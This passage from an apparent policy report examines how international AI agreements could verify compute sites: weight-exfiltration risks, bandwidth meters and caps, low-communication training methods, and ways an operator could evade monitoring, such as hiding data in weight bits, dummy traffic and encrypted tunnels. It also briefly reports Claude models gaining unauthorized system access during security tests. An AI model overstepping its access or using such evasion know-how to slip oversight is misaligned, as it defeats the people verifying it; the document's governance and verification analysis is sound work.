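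Critics have argued that Anthropic does not meet even this standard. Claude runs on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as on Anthropic's own service. The critics say an espionage team at one of these companies could, with an executive's approval, get physical access to the machines and extract the weights. They consider this unlikely, but point out that the standard includes protection against corporate espionage teams and that few readers would take "insiders" to include another company's staff.

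Anthropic staff replied that ASL-3 protections apply to every cloud deployment. One of them first said the scenario was outside the standard's scope, then explained that the standard does cover partner employees who have physical access but no authorization to use the weights. Their impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such employees. Others noted that some cloud hardware prevents even the provider's most privileged staff from reading customers' data. The critics doubted that this protection would hold against a skilled team with unlimited access to the equipment. The public evidence does not settle the dispute, because Anthropic has not disclosed the details of its arrangements with partners. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent security, and its non-exhaustive list of examples includes audit logs and access approval but not limits on outbound traffic.

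An agreement between states would have to deal with the attackers that ASL-3 excludes. A government could order a data center's owner to copy a model, or the owner could do it with the government's consent. Either would control the network equipment and have authorized staff. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that no frontier AI developer, including Anthropic, currently meets the bar for stopping nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders.

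A limit also covers only the outbound connections that its designers know about. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The models reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. No weights were lost, but a similar mistake on a system that held them could give a thief a connection with no limit.

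### When the operator is the one sending the weights

Anthropic sets its own limit and wants it to work. An operator under an agreement may instead want to send a checkpoint to an undeclared site, and it would know the thresholds, receive the alarms and decide on the exceptions. The verifier would therefore need its own meter, or one that the operator cannot secretly alter, and alarms that go to both parties. It would also need the kind of rates and caveats that Anthropic withholds from the public to avoid helping attackers, though the two parties could keep these confidential.

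An operator can also free bandwidth for a transfer more easily than a thief can. Customers would complain if a thief took the bandwidth that carries their answers, but an operator can announce maintenance or move its customers to another site. The previous section assumed 100 Mb/s of logs and administration for a site that only trains models. If the operator stopped sending logs, it could use that allowance alone to send out the 4-bit release in 35 hours, and a verifier who checks only that traffic stays below the cap would not detect the transfer.

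Operators with several inference sites could also transfer the weights faster, because each site holds a complete copy of the model. If ten sites each sent a different tenth of the file at 10 Mb/s, the transfer would take 35 hours instead of 14 days. A verifier would therefore have to set limits based on the total outbound traffic from all of an operator's sites. Even then, an operator could send the file slowly. At 1 Mb/s the 4-bit release would take 144 days, by which time newer models might have made it less valuable, though not necessarily harmless.

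Low caps would also obstruct legitimate work. Anthropic serves its main models on three outside cloud platforms as well as its own, so each new version has to leave the place where it was trained. Sending 5.6 TB to one site takes more than five days at 100 Mb/s. Operators would need a faster route for approved transfers, and the verifier would need to make sure it carried nothing else.

The agreement would also have to define a breach differently from a company's security policy. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) classes the "unauthorized exfiltration" of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, but a transfer that the company's own management orders is authorized in the ordinary sense. Under the agreement, any transfer that the verifier had not approved would be a breach, regardless of who ordered it.

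### Approving a checkpoint transfer

Anthropic's internal procedure for access to weights is a partial template for approving transfers under an agreement. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. For a transfer, the verifier could be the second person.

The operator would declare the transfer in advance, giving the sending and receiving sites, the model, the file size, the number format, a hash of the file and the transfer period. After approval, the fast route would open for that period only. The verifier would compare the metered bytes with the declared size, allowing for packet headers and resent packets, and both sites would check the hash. Encryption changes a file's hash, so the parties would have to agree whether to hash the file before or after encrypting it.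 If they hashed the encrypted version, the verifier would also need the key.

Matching sizes and hashes do not prove that the file contains only the declared model. A 16-bit copy of Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion numbers, and the model would probably still work if the operator overwrote the last four bits of each. Those bits could hold 1.4 TB, enough for a second model of the same size in a 4-bit format. The file's size would still match, and so would its hash if the operator calculated it after the change. Requiring the most compact usable format would leave less room for hidden data. The verifier could also require the operator to register a hash of the checkpoint when training ends, before the operator knows what it might want to hide.

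The verifier would then have to confirm that the receiving site runs the model it received. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its production systems come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which has already helped it find one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic designed the check to protect its own systems from tampering, so a verifier would need a version that does not depend on trusting the operator. Such a check could link the outputs at the receiving site to the approved file, but it could not rule out other copies.

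Every approved transfer also creates another site from which the weights can be sent out. The receiving site would need its own outbound limit and would have to follow the same approval procedure before passing the weights on. For routine updates, the verifier could give standing approval to a fixed list of sites, with a new hash for each version. Backup sites would need the same controls, because they hold everything needed to run the model.

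## Training one model at several sites with Decoupled DiLoCo and INTELLECT-2

When two sites train one model together and exchange full gradients at every step, each sends the other a huge amount of data, 105 PB in the Motif-sized example. Operators no longer have to train that way, because since 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere have cut the traffic between sites by a factor of a hundred or more. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, can also run at many sites that never exchange gradients. The evidence a verifier could find on the external links therefore depends on the training method.

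### From an exchange at every step to a continuous stream

In data-parallel training, the standard method, copies of the model exchange gradients after every step. If the copies are at different sites, no site can begin the next step until the exchange finishes, so a slow link or a single failed machine leaves the chips at every site idle.

With two sites, each sends one full set of gradients per step and receives one. Larger groups often pass the data around a ring, in which each site sends to one neighbor and receives from the other. For n sites, each site then sends

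size of the gradients × 2(n − 1) ÷ n

This comes to one full set for two sites and 1.75 sets for eight. It never exceeds two sets, so adding sites to a two-site run can at most double the traffic on any one site's links.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo* (short for "distributed low-communication"), let each site train alone for many steps between exchanges. One round works as follows:

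1. All sites start from the same weights.
2. Each site takes H training steps on its own data, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The difference, called the outer gradient, captures everything that the site changed during the round.
4. The sites average their outer gradients, and a second optimizer applies the average to the starting weights. The next round begins from the result.

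With eight groups of chips, this method performed as well as fully synchronous training and needed 500 times less communication. But each exchange is still as large as before. The links carry nothing for H steps, and then the chips wait while the whole model is sent at once.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) removed most of that burst with three changes. First, the sites divide the model into fragments and exchange them at different times. With two fragments and H = 100, for example, one fragment crosses at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. Second, the sites keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge it a step or more later. Third, the sender rounds each number in the outer gradient to 4 bits.

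For a model with one billion parameters trained on 25 billion tokens, the streaming method exchanged 1.1 TB, compared with 441 TB for data-parallel training. The two methods reached almost the same prediction error (a loss of 2.66 against 2.67). Over a 1 Gb/s link, the run would take 0.88 hours instead of 109. Douillard and colleagues also simulated models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, the streaming method needed links of 1 to 5 Gb/s, while data-parallel training needed 100, 200 and 300 Gb/s respectively. The bandwidth the streaming method needs can fall as models grow, because the computing time per step increases faster than the data to exchange.

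Sites that use the streaming method must still wait for one another, so one stalled site delays the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google DeepMind and Google Research, April 2026) describes a method that removes this dependence. Independent "learners", each a group of chips with its own copy of the model, train continuously and report their progress to a central synchronizer. When a fragment of the model is due for an update, the synchronizer collects it from the learners that have reported in time, and it needs only one. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text, updates the fragment and sends it back. Each learner then overwrites its own version and continues training.

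In the team's experiments, the model had 24 fragments and the synchronizer updated each one every 24 steps. Each learner therefore sent one fragment and received one at every step.

### Google's experiments

The team compared eight decoupled learners with data-parallel training on variants of Google's Gemma 4 models. The scores below are average percentages over seven text benchmarks and seven vision benchmarks.

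| Parameters | Training tokens | Text: data-parallel | Text: decoupled | Vision: data-parallel | Vision: decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

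The differences are small and go in both directions, and the two long runs show no loss of quality.

A separate experiment tested the effect of distance. According to Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over wide-area links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, a bandwidth Douillard describes as relatively achievable with existing connections between data centers. In the technical paper, three of the eight learners were in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. They trained at about the same speed as eight learners in a single data center.

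Google also reports that the run was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods, but this figure is a poor guide to the speedup well-prepared operators would get. The conventional data-parallel run used the same low-bandwidth links, and the team calls the comparison "somewhat contrived" because a large project would reserve more bandwidth in advance. The evidence about quality comes from the smaller models in the table, since the 12-billion-parameter run is evidence only about speed.

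The announcement's bandwidth figures of 198 Gb/s for data-parallel training and 0.84 Gb/s for the new method come from a simulation. It assumes a 5-billion-parameter model, eight data centers, one-second steps and chips that compute 95% of the time. At 16 bits per number instead of 4, the new method needs 3.3 Gb/s. With five-second steps, the three figures fall to 40, 0.17 and 0.68 Gb/s.

Rounding to fewer than 4 bits does not work well yet. In tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, 4-bit exchange raised the loss by 0.09% relative to 16-bit exchange, while 2-bit exchange raised it by 32% and 1-bit exchange by 83%. But a verifier can't treat 4 bits as a permanent minimum, because the team did not try the more advanced compression it mentions.

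Other researchers have had worse results with low-communication training. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 550-million-parameter chatbot with the original DiLoCo method. The model looked only somewhat worse than a conventionally trained one after the first stage of training, but it fell far behind after training on conversations. It scored 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is no better than guessing, while the conventionally trained model scored 33%. Returning to data-parallel training for the later stages did not fix this.

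Google's team reports the opposite for its 5-billion-parameter models. After identical later training, the decoupled model scored lower on a harder version of MMLU (18.6% against 21.4%) but higher on grade-school mathematics (35.4% against 23.8%) and slightly higher on coding and multilingual questions. Acker and colleagues note that earlier work found a smaller gap for larger models, but they expect the gap to remain noticeable. An agreement would cover models far larger than either group tested, so a verifier should plan for the method to work.

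### Average traffic per site

The average rate at which a site sends synchronization data, and receives it, is

rate = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ (steps between exchanges × seconds per step)

The calculations here apply this formula to a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters and 10-second steps. They do not come from Google.

| Exchange | Rate in each direction | Volume in each direction per day |
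|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, every step | 1,600 Gb/s | 17 PB |
| 16 bits, every 24 steps | 67 Gb/s | 720 TB |
| 4 bits, every 24 steps | 17 Gb/s | 180 TB |
| 4 bits, every 100 steps | 4 Gb/s | 43 TB |

Infrequent exchange and 4-bit rounding together reduce the traffic from 1.6 terabits per second to about 17 Gb/s, a factor of 96.

The figures assume two sites that exchange every parameter once per round, including all the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Eight sites in a ring would each send 1.75 times as much, or 29 Gb/s instead of 17. The 4-bit figures also assume that each site hosts its own part of the synchronizer. The team tested compression on the data that those parts exchange with one another, so a learner that sent 16-bit fragments to a distant synchronizer would need 67 Gb/s. Packet headers, resent data and restarts would add to all these rates. The largest assumption is that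 the method works at one trillion parameters, more than a hundred times the size of the largest model in the quality table.

For a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps, the formula gives 0.83 Gb/s between two sites. Google's simulation gives 0.53 Gb/s for chips that compute 99% of the time. The formula's estimate is somewhat high but of the right order of magnitude.

Slower steps lower the rate. The Motif-sized run in the earlier example took 167,000 steps in 90 days, or about 47 seconds per step. With 314 billion parameters, 4 bits per parameter and an exchange every 24 steps, each site would send the other 1.1 Gb/s. This matches the earlier estimate for synchronization "cut a hundredfold", and a verifier could miss that much traffic on a single day but not over a month.

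The trillion-parameter run would be easier to notice at the 200,000-GPU inference site. An extra 180 TB a day would more than double the estimated 120 TB of inbound text. It would add less than 3% to outbound traffic, and an increase that small would take about a month of totals to reach three standard deviations. If the site served AI agents and normally received 300 Gb/s, the extra data would add only about 6% to inbound traffic.

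### Reinforcement learning at scattered sites

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and a trainer adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, which can take place far from the trainer. The sites that do it need only a recent copy of the weights and do not need to communicate with one another.

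Prime Intellect, a company that rents out GPUs and releases open models, divided the work this way in May 2025. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers around the world generated the attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model while a central cluster did the training. The central cluster sent each new version of the weights to relay servers. Volunteers' machines downloaded the weights, checked their hash, worked on the problems and returned the answers. Other machines then checked that the answers came from the right version of the model.

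Broadcasting the 62 GB of weights to all the volunteers took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second (Mb/s). Each training step used 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 problems, and took 21 to 22 minutes. The broadcasts did not delay training, because the volunteers could keep working with weights up to two steps old.

The 4,096 answers sent back would have totaled only about half a gigabyte of text, at 4 bytes per token, even if each had reached the maximum length of about 32,000 tokens. A volunteer's machine therefore received more than a hundred times as much data as it returned, not counting the data used to check the answers.

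The run improved the starting model only slightly. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to the extensive reinforcement learning the starting model had already undergone. INTELLECT-2 is better evidence that the logistics of distributed training are workable than that volunteers can produce a leading model.

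For an agreement that permits inference but restricts training, INTELLECT-2's division of labor matters more than its scores. The volunteers' machines did about 4.5 times as much computing as the training cluster, and all of it was inference. A verifier who checked such a site's power use or re-ran its work would find only that it was running a model. The evidence that it was helping to train one would be the new set of weights arriving over its external link about every 20 minutes.

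In November 2025, Prime Intellect released a larger model, *INTELLECT-3*, which it trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. According to the research firm Sacra, the model has 106 billion parameters and was trained on 512 NVIDIA H200 GPUs. A 16-bit copy takes up 212 GB and would take 48 minutes to broadcast at INTELLECT-2's average speed.

Newer methods avoid sending the full copy. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) uses the fact that reinforcement learning changes the weights very little in each update. The trainer keeps the weights at high precision, but the sites that generate answers use 16-bit copies, in which most values are exactly the same after one update. The trainer sends only the values that changed, which reduces a 14 GB transfer to 140 MB without any loss of accuracy. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes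 another lossless method that reduces the transfer by about as much. According to *AReaL-DTE* (2026), a system called SparrowRL already sends such partial updates over wide-area networks.

A hundredfold reduction would have cut INTELLECT-2's broadcasts to 620 MB per step, an average of less than 4 Mb/s for each receiving site. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because the trainer made eight updates between broadcasts, which would have changed more of the values than a single update would. A site that joins the run, or returns after missing several updates, still needs one complete copy of the weights.

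### Signatures in flow records

Each training method should leave a recognizable pattern in the flow records if the operator does nothing to disguise it.

| Method | Timing | Endpoints | Balance at a participating site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | A burst at every step, seconds apart | A few fixed sites | Equal in and out |
| DiLoCo | A burst the size of the model after every H steps | A few fixed sites | Equal in and out |
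| Streaming or Decoupled DiLoCo | Nearly constant for weeks | A few fixed sites, or one hub | Roughly equal in and out |
| Reinforcement learning with full weights | One file of constant size per training step | A trainer, relays or a storage service | Almost all inbound at sites that generate answers |

DiLoCo's bursts of traffic would be easy to spot. If sites training the trillion-parameter model exchanged 16-bit outer gradients every 100 steps, 2 TB would cross the link in each direction every 17 minutes. A 400 Gb/s link would be full for 40 seconds and then carry no synchronization traffic for the next 16 minutes.

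The balance between inbound and outbound traffic is useful only if the verifier measures it over a site's total traffic. In a ring of three or more sites, each site sends to one neighbor and receives from another, so every connection looks like a one-way transfer even though each site's totals balance. With a single hub, each learner exchanges data only with the hub. A hub that served eight learners at 17 Gb/s each would send and receive about 133 Gb/s. Because the synchronizer runs on ordinary processors, the hub could be a building without any AI chips, which a register of AI data centers might leave out.

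Timing can also vary between sites. *HeLoCo* (Al Asif, Diem and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of DiLoCo in which each worker sends its update as soon as it finishes. The five workers took between 0.74 and 7.50 seconds per step. The fastest sent 58% of all updates, and the two slowest together sent 12%. The updates were all the same size, so a verifier could still look for a repeated byte count, but should not expect every site to send at the same time or equally often.

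Much of this pattern disappears if the meter writes only one entry per connection. Two sites can keep a connection open for weeks, and the flow record would then contain a single start time, end time and total. A verifier would need the meter to log long connections at fixed intervals. One-minute entries would show DiLoCo's bursts clearly, but only packet timing could reveal the ten-second rhythm of Decoupled DiLoCo.

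When a site recovers from a failure, a large one-way transfer interrupts the steady exchange between sites. In Google's system, a learner that has been absent for too long copies the weights and the optimizer's data from another learner, and the copy must arrive within 24 steps. For the trillion-parameter model, at 12 bytes per parameter, this means sending 12 TB in four minutes, or 400 Gb/s. An operator could allow more time and accept an older copy, but the interruption would still occur whenever a site joined or recovered.

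In INTELLECT-2, relay servers sat between the trainer and the volunteers, so a volunteer's flow records would contain the relays' addresses but not the trainer's. Each machine also chose among several relays based on speed and reliability. A verifier with records from a single site would see repeated downloads from a few servers, much like software updates. Records from many sites would be more informative, because software updates rarely arrive every 20 minutes and at the same size each time.

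### How smoothing weakens the signatures

Streaming and Decoupled DiLoCo smooth the traffic for ordinary engineering reasons. Google's team found that dividing a model by layers produced fragments of very different sizes and left some steps with nothing to send. They instead sorted the model's components into 24 groups of roughly equal size, which lowered peak bandwidth without hurting model quality. Douillard and colleagues suggest in a footnote to their streaming paper that sites could go further and send a "constant bitstream" of randomly chosen parameters. The packet timing of such a stream would not reveal any rhythm.

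An operator could also route the stream through an encrypted tunnel that carries backups and database copies between the same two sites. The stream would then have the same endpoints as the legitimate traffic, and the operator could fill any gaps with dummy data. Reinforcement learning is even easier to hide when the trainer sends only the changed values, because those transfers are small and vary in size.

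A perfectly steady stream has the disadvantage of standing out in the early morning, when user traffic is low. The operator can't shift synchronization from night to day, because it can be delayed only briefly. In the streaming experiments, model quality barely suffered when fragments arrived up to 10 steps late, which is 100 seconds with 10-second steps.

The operator could, however, change how many sites take part. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo paper simulated a day-night cycle in which up to 12 temporary learners joined four permanent ones when spare chips became available. Training still reached similar quality, and in the largest case it took 62% of the usual time. If an inference site lent its chips at night, synchronization traffic would rise as user traffic fell, so the site's total traffic would vary less over the day. A verifier could still notice that outbound traffic no longer followed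 demand by comparing the link record with the number of answers served.

Smoothing the traffic doesn't change its total volume. The trillion-parameter run moves 180 TB a day in each direction no matter how evenly the operator spreads it, and dummy data can only add to that. A verifier who adds up the bytes sent between each pair of sites over weeks would therefore have stronger evidence than one who looks for bursts. To reduce the total, the operator would have to exchange data less often or compress it further, and either can make the model worse. A bandwidth cap might force the operator to do so.

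### When heavy traffic between sites is normal

Large developers openly train models across several sites, so heavy traffic between two data centers does not by itself suggest a violation. Google says it trained its Gemini 2.5 models using synchronous data-parallel training on chips in multiple data centers, which requires the sites to exchange data at every step. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that a dedicated network would connect its new AI data center in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin so that both could work on the same training job.

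Smaller developers do this too. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, describes its reinforcement learning system as "spanning multiple regions". Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a software engineering model trained in two phases, ending with large-scale reinforcement learning. The newsletter machinelearningatscale, in *Cursor Composer 2 report deep dive*, puts the model at 1.04 trillion parameters and counts three regions with GPUs and four with ordinary processors. Cursor sent new weights to an outside inference company, Fireworks, through Amazon's S3 storage service. Flow records at either end of the transfer would show large transfers to and from a cloud storage provider, but no direct connection between the trainer and the machines that generated answers.

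Operators also have reasons other than secrecy to adopt these methods. Google developed Decoupled DiLoCo mainly to cope with hardware failures. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, eight decoupled learners spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for data-parallel training that could drop failed machines. Douillard also presents the method as a way to use idle chips wherever they are and to combine different generations of hardware. If the method becomes common, legitimate synchronization will produce steady, moderate traffic between many pairs of sites, as a hidden run would.

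A verifier would then have to compare the traffic with a declared training run. The operator would report the participating sites, the number of parameters, the bits per parameter, the steps between exchanges and the time per step. The formula gives the expected rate, and the operator would have to explain any traffic well above it. The verifier would also need to check each value, because a false value that raises the expected rate would leave room for undeclared traffic. If the operator declared 16-bit exchange for a trillion-parameter model but used 4 bits, it would have 50 Gb/s to spare, enough to synchronize three more models of the same size.

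The training software can provide some of the evidence. Streaming DiLoCo fixes the exchange schedule before training begins, so an operator could file it in advance. Decoupled DiLoCo's schedule depends on failures and delays, but the system can record an "event tape" of which learners contributed to each update, how many tokens they processed and when they failed or recovered. Google's team can use the tape to repeat a run and obtain exactly the same weights. A verifier could compare the tape with the flow records and re-run a sample of the steps on trusted hardware. An operator could leave a second, undeclared run off the tape, but its traffic would still add to the bytes on any metered link.

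## Capping links in Lucid Computing's design and MIRI's test

Capping a link's speed requires less interpretation of its traffic than metering it, because a cap makes some kinds of training too slow to be worth attempting. To choose a cap, a designer estimates the most bandwidth that legitimate inference needs, adds headroom, and then calculates what training an operator could still do at that speed. The main proposals put the cap around small groups of GPUs inside the data center rather than on the building's external links, where the same cap would restrict training much less.

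### Choosing a cap

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart (2024) worked through an example with Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model from Meta, on groups of 128 GPUs. A group reading requests at full speed takes in about 40,000 tokens per second, or 85 kilobytes per second (KB/s) at 17 bits per token. If the same group trained the model with other groups and exchanged full gradients at every step, it would send and receive 131 GB/s, about 1.5 million times as much.

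Low-communication training narrows this gap. Scher and Thiergart allowed for exchanges that are 100 times less frequent and 100 times smaller, in which case training still needs 13.1 MB/s. To slow even that run about a hundredfold, they suggested a cap of 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) in each direction. This cap is only one and a half times what inference needs, and they offer it as an illustration.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, derives a similar cap from actual use. Google announced in May 2025 that it was processing 480 trillion tokens a month, and the essay estimates that Google's computing power in late 2025 was equivalent to about 3 million NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Spreading the tokens evenly across those GPUs gives about 20 KB/s of incoming text for a rack of 100, and the essay suggests a cap of 100 KB/s. The token count is older than the chip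 count, and the average includes chips that were idle or training, so a rack that only answers users would need more.

Two proposals from the summer of 2026 allow more bandwidth. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested a limit of 1 MB/s between machines with two GPUs each, and Lucid Computing recommends 1 Gb/s for a group of 72 GPUs.

| Proposal | Cap in each direction | GPUs in the group | Cap per GPU |
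|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 1 Mb/s | 128 | 0.008 Mb/s |
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* | 0.8 Mb/s | about 100 | 0.008 Mb/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 8 Mb/s | 2 | 4 Mb/s |
| Lucid Computing | 1,000 Mb/s | 72 | 14 Mb/s |

The caps per GPU differ by a factor of almost 1,800, mainly because the designers planned for different inference workloads. Lucid Computing assumes that each group of newer chips reads 450,000 tokens per second, or 1.8 MB/s of text. It triples this to allow for packaging and retries, raises it to 30 to 60 MB/s to make room for image-heavy requests, then doubles the result to reach 125 MB/s (1 Gb/s). If an agreement allowed only text, the same method would give an inbound cap of about 12 MB/s, a tenth as high, which would make training across groups ten times slower.

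Lucid's outbound estimate leaves out the packaging around streamed text. With packaging, at 250 bytes per token, a group would send 25 MB/s, which still fits under the cap. At the peak speed SemiAnalysis gives for NVIDIA's B300 chip, 72 GPUs would send 286 MB/s, which exceeds the cap unless the operator adds the packaging outside the group.

### How Lucid's design works

In Lucid Computing's design, published in August 2026, the operator divides its GPUs into groups of 72, each a rack of NVIDIA's GB200 system. One group can run a model with six trillion parameters, which is Lucid's estimate of the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable. A traffic shaper, a device that holds traffic below a set rate, limits each group's connection to 1 Gb/s in each direction, averaged over a minute. Lucid also calls this connection "north-south", although it leads out of the group rather than out of the building.

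Groups cannot contact one another directly. Every request passes through a router that sends it to a randomly chosen group, so an operator who disguised training data as requests could not choose which group received them. Inspectors check the machines for undeclared network hardware, and cameras and enclosures protect the cables. The verifier never has to read customers' data or handle the weights, as it might if it re-ran samples of the work.

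Random routing would also make legitimate use less efficient. Normally, a KV cache stores a model's intermediate results for text it has already processed, so the next turn of a conversation requires processing only the new text. Agents depend heavily on this cache because each turn often adds one tool result to a long context, as *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) notes. Under random routing, the next turn usually reaches a different group, which has to process the whole conversation again. If an agent adds the same amount of text in each of 50 turns, the total amount of text processed rises about 25-fold. Lucid's cap allows for the resent text, but the company leaves the effect on performance to further research.

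Operators that read requests and generate answers on separate machines, as DeepSeek does, also have to send the KV cache between them. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) puts this traffic at about 60 Gb/s for one copy of the model MiniMax-M2.5 with requests of 32,000 tokens. That is about 60 times Lucid's cap, so both stages would have to run in the same group. Web searches and code execution would have to move out of the group, because the group's only permitted connection carries requests and answers.

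### Where the 350-fold estimate comes from

The design is meant to stop an operator from secretly training a model much larger than the groups can run. Lucid Computing estimates that training a model with 60 trillion parameters, for example, would take at least about 350 times as much GPU time under the restrictions as without them.

At 8 bytes per parameter, the weights and optimizer data take up 480 TB, while a group has 30.5 TB of fast memory. The operator therefore has to split one copy of the model across 16 groups, each holding a stage of consecutive layers, which is called pipeline parallelism. Each stage sends its outputs, called activations, to the next stage, and gradients later travel back the same way. The data for each token crosses 15 boundaries in each direction, at about 32 KB per crossing, or roughly 1 MB in total.

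Without a cap, a group's chips could process 12,000 training tokens per second. To keep them busy, it would have to receive

12,000 tokens per second × 0.98 MB ≈ 11.8 GB/s

11.8 GB/s ÷ 0.125 GB/s ≈ 94

The cap alone therefore makes training 94 times slower. Random routing adds to this, because only one group in about 15.7 holds the stage that a given piece of data is meant for, and the rest of the deliveries are wasted:

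94 × 15.7 ≈ 1,480

Lucid then assumes that the operator can compress the activations fourfold. This lowers the figure to about 370, which Lucid rounds to 350. The estimate leaves out breakdowns and waiting time, which would slow a real run further. In Lucid's example, a run of 40 trillion tokens takes 69 million GPU-hours without restrictions and 26 billion with them. An operator with 720,000 GPUs would need about four years to finish the restricted run.

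These numbers come from the appendix that Lucid generated with Claude, whose own headline figure is a more cautious 100-fold. Lucid develops verification products, so it has a commercial interest in the result, and nobody had built or attacked the design when it appeared. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project to test traffic shaping, random routing and other methods. A government-funded institute will plan the attacks independently, and the results will be public even if they are bad. The test system has 16 GPUs, less than a quarter of one group.

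Random routing also works only if the operator cannot rearrange the groups. An operator who could put every group with the same stage behind one router would avoid misdeliveries, and the slowdown would fall to a factor of 94, or about 25 with fourfold compression. Lucid Computing therefore wants an auditor to assign groups to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. After each reshuffle, the operator would need 30 to 70 hours per group to move the training data back through the capped links. Lucid would also limit storage inside each group, since more storage means fewer stages and fewer wasted deliveries.

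### Better compression weakens the estimate

Fourfold compression is the assumption most open to doubt. Lucid treats even eightfold compression as unproven for a model of this size, but researchers have achieved much stronger compression with small models. Pluralis Research reported up to 100-fold compression in *Subspace Networks* (2025), then used about that much in a public training run. In that run, described in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs on ordinary internet connections, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The model had seven stages, and its final quality was close to that of a conventionally trained one.

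Other results are more mixed. *ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-billion-parameter model that was trained with 100-fold compression and reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 21.60, against 21.75 without compression. But the compressed model used the Muon optimizer and the uncompressed one used AdamW, which learns more slowly in the same paper's tests, so the comparison probably understates the harm from compression. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that the Pluralis method lost considerable accuracy at high compression ratios. In a model with 150 million parameters, the paper's own method stayed close to uncompressed quality at 16-fold compression.

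Sixteenfold compression would reduce Lucid's 1,480 to about 93, and hundredfold compression would reduce it to 15. At 15, the operator with 720,000 GPUs would finish in two months instead of four years. The result may not carry over to Lucid's example, because all of these experiments used models at least 7,000 times smaller and compression errors accumulate from stage to stage, but 350 is still not a safe lower limit.

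But synchronization would slow such a run, because the 720,000 GPUs would hold 625 copies of the model that have to be kept in sync. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) found that DiLoCo-type training can be combined with compressed pipelines with a modest loss of quality, in tests on models of up to a billion parameters. Lucid Computing treats the synchronization traffic, about 2 MB per token, as negligible, although by its own figures uncompressed activations before routing come to only 1 MB per token.

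Lucid's inputs allow a rough estimate of the slowdown. One update for a 60-trillion-parameter model is 60 TB at 8 bits per parameter. Each group needs only a sixteenth of that, but random routing would force it to receive roughly the whole update, which takes 5.6 days at 1 Gb/s. If the copies synchronized every 100 steps, with 4 million tokens per copy in each step, the computing between synchronizations would take 35 minutes, so the run would be about 230 times slower than normal. With 4-bit updates every 500 steps, it would be 23 times slower. The design could therefore still impede a run of this size, but less so as synchronization methods improve.

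### Training that fits under the cap

Lucid Computing makes no claim about fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), reinforcement learning within a group, or models that fit into one group. These exclusions cover large training runs. At 8 bytes per parameter, a group has enough memory to train a model with 3.8 trillion parameters, more than Kimi K3 has. On Lucid's assumptions about chip speed, one group could train a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens in about 13 months without sending anything over the capped link.

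Several groups could work faster by exchanging updates. Each would hold a complete copy of the model, so every group would need the same update and random routing would waste nothing. For DeepSeek's model with 1.6 trillion parameters, an update at 4 bits per parameter would be 0.8 TB and would take 1.8 hours to reach a group.

Reinforcement learning is also a problem because it requires little communication, as *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* points out. At Lucid's cap, the 62 GB of weights that INTELLECT-2 broadcast at each step would take a little over eight minutes to arrive, less than the 14 minutes the real broadcast took. At the 1 Mb/s that Scher and Thiergart suggest, the same transfer would take almost six days.

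### MIRI's test with four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on real hardware under Scher's supervision, and MIRI's technical governance team published the results in July 2026. The test ran training and inference in turn on two machines joined by a 100 Gb/s link, each with two A100 GPUs. Monitoring software read the network counters every 15 seconds, and the traffic graphs show five-minute averages.

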